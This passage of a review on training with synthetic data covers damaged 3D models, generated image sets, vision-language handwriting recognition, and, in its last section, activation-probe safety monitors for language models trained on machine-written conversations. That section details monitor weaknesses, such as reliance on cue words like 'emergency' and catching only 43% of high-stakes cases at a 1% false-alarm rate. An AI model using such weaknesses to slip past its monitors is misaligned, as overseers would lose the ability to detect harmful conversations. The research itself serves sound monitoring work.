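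The researchers then damaged the 3D models in ways that are common when scanning real objects. Dimming the light to 10% of its normal strength hardly changed the average score, which was 81.1. Heavy surface noise, which deforms the object's shape, lowered the average to 65.7. The score for a pitcher fell much further, from 90.4 to 4.7, and the detector most often mistook it for a coffee can. A handwritten Gujarati 6 caused a similar problem in the digit experiments, where the training set contained only another form of the digit.

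Sudhakar and colleagues started from a detector already trained on ordinary photographs, while Tang and Jia started from random weights. This and the matched scene probably account for part of the difference between their results.

### Images made by generative models

Synthetic training images can come from 3D renderings or from image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which learn from real photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 training images of each of 200 kinds of object, then tested the resulting classifiers on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the names of the objects, accuracy tended to fall as the generators became newer and better at following prompts.

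Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a loss of variety. They distinguish density, which counts how many generated images lie close to real ones, from coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby. If a generator draws a thousand convincing dogs, all in studio portraits, judging the pictures one by one would not reveal the lack of variety. Density may be high because each picture resembles some real photograph, but coverage is low because none resembles the photographs of dogs in other settings.

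The synthetic images also had unrealistic fine texture. The gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones was smaller for classifiers that used only estimated depth, which removes colour and texture, than for classifiers that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. More detailed prompts improved the results, but a language model wrote those prompts by describing real photographs from the training set. Someone who has those photographs and their labels could train on them directly.

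In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) report that a classifier trained on synthetic images did better than one trained on real images. They trained an image generator on 130,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. An existing network, DINOv2, computes a list of numbers from a real photograph, and the generator uses that list instead of a text prompt to draw new images with similar content. The table shows how well a ResNet-50 classified real photographs after training on different sets of images.

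| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 130,000 real photographs | 77.3% |
| The same number of generated images | 69.4% |
| Four times as many generated images | 79.3% |
| Images from a generator given only the class, at the best size | 68.5% |
| Real photographs with the best ordinary augmentation | 81.6% |
| Real photographs and twice as many generated images | 82.2% |

Here, quadrupling the number of images raised accuracy by about ten points, whereas a hundredfold increase had hardly helped Tang and Jia. This is probably because the generated images start from descriptions of about 130,000 real photographs, so the set inherits much of their variety. The larger sets reuse these descriptions with new random noise to make several different images for each photograph. Because the images depend on these photographs, and the generator had already trained on all of them, the experiment isn't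 evidence that synthetic data can replace real data that nobody has collected. The comparison with 77.3% also favors the synthetic sets, because ordinary augmentation of the same photographs gave a higher score than any purely synthetic set.

*CLUE* (2025) also suggests that variety matters. Its generator learned from 2,700 images, and the researchers trained classifiers on up to 27,000 generated ones. When a setting kept the images' style diverse, the larger sets improved results by 4.68%. With less diversity, or with the unmodified generator, adding images did not consistently improve results.

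### Vision-language models and handwriting

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can try to read handwriting without special training. *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models* tests three such models, LLaVA 1.6, Kosmos-2 and InstructBLIP, on the seven collections. Their character error rates were between 75% and 95%, much worse than those of most specialised recognisers on unfamiliar documents. But these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the figures don't indicate how well current models read handwriting.

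TrOCR, a model built specifically to read text, had an error rate of 6.8% on IAM, 17% to 18% on the two older English collections and 93% on the old German manuscripts. Its developers had fine-tuned the handwriting versions on IAM, which probably explains why the error rate was lowest there.

An older result shows how much the answer can depend on the training data. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. Without further training, it read only 88% of MNIST digits correctly, no better than the classifier without hidden layers that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training images and found almost none that resembled MNIST digits, which shows that even a collection of that size can leave out a kind of image that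 people find easy.

A current model's training images almost certainly include photographs and scans of handwritten pages. If it reads handwriting well, we can't tell from its score whether it learns better from the same data or has seen more handwriting. A fair test would train a current design only on fonts and then give it handwriting. The nearest evidence is the comparison by Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, where every recogniser had the same training data and the larger designs had no advantage. Those recognisers were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

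### Safety monitors trained on synthetic conversations

Companies that run language models want to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, but they have few labelled examples, so developers often use a language model to write more. One kind of detector trained on such text is an activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation.

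In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, five of which contain text written by people. The probes transferred well, with an average AUROC of about 92%. AUROC here measures how well the probes' scores separate high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones.

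The researchers had to revise the training data to get this result, because GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on particular words to signal high stakes. They had GPT-4o invent varied situations before writing the texts, and varied the tone, length, language and style. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probe still relied partly on such words. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

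The probes also had an advantage over a digit classifier trained on fonts, because the language model underneath them, Llama-3.3-70B, had already learned from an enormous amount of real text. Only the small classifier on top depended on synthetic examples.

A classifier with an AUROC of 92% can still miss many cases. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. Among 10,000 conversations, 100 of them high-stakes, it would catch about 43 and raise about 99 false alarms. The best language model in the comparison, used directly as a classifier, caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate.

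The test may also have been somewhat easy. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled the test conversations, and the researchers removed conversations it labelled ambiguous. A probe could score well partly by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes, although people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them.

The probes did worst, relative to other methods, on a mental health dataset, and McKenzie and colleagues do not know why. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In its comparison, synthetic patients stayed emotionally steady throughout a conversation, while real people's feelings shifted. The synthetic conversations also contained more hedging, but their vocabulary was more varied. Training text can therefore be more diverse than real text by one measure and still lack the emotional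 shifts of real conversations. Nobody has tested whether this explains the probes' errors.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote up to 590 training conversations for each target. A general prompt only defined the target, while a detailed one also described the kinds of conversation in the test. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

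| Target | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Trained on the test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 84–90% | 93–95% | 98% |
| Harmful replies | 87–89% | 86–91% | At least 98% |
| Following instructions | 67–79% | 71–93% | 98% |

Transfer was good for high-stakes situations and poor for following instructions, although the same probe can learn all three targets almost perfectly from suitable data. Adding more conversations from a general prompt could make the probe worse. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the conversations, the AUROC for following instructions fell from 78% with 80 conversations to 71% with 590.

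To find the cause, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time. For all three targets, a probe needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples of a given kind to make half of its eventual progress on that kind. The targets differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on other kinds, with an AUROC of 98% for high-stakes situations, 86% for harmful replies and 80% for following instructions. An unjustified refusal and an answer that contradicts a supplied document are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe to detect one apparently teaches it little about the other.

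The paper turns this into a rule for how much data a mixed set needs. If there are $K$ kinds of conversation and $T$ is the AUROC of a probe on kinds it hasn't trained on, the mixed set needs about

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

times as many examples as a set made up of just one kind would need for that kind. If transfer is perfect, $T$ is 1 and so is $R$. If it is no better than chance, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$, because every kind needs its own examples. With six kinds and a $T$ of 0.8, the rule gives 3, while the measured value for following instructions was about 5. The rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 test sets when the training conversations came from existing datasets, and for 8 of 13 when language models wrote them.

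Covering every kind of example did not close the gap. Probes trained on generated examples of the right kind levelled off at an AUROC of 84% to 96% as examples were added. Probes trained on conversations from the same sources as the test data reached 99% to 100%. Many of those conversations are partly artificial, with templated refusals or replies rewritten by a language model, so the remaining gap is between different ways of producing text as well as between synthetic and real text.

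*BARRED* (2026) trains safety classifiers only on synthetic text and tries to improve both the coverage and the labels of that text. It splits a written policy into separate dimensions, generates examples across them, and has language models debate whether each label is right. The resulting small classifiers were more accurate than much larger models, and the paper reports that both the split into dimensions and the debate were critical to this result.

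A few examples from the setting where a monitor will be used can also help a lot. Checkervarty had a language model write the prompts from a sample of similar conversations, which raised the AUROC on individual test sets by up to 23 points. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with just 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets. Probes trained first on synthetic text outperformed probes trained only on target conversations, even when 256 target conversations were available.
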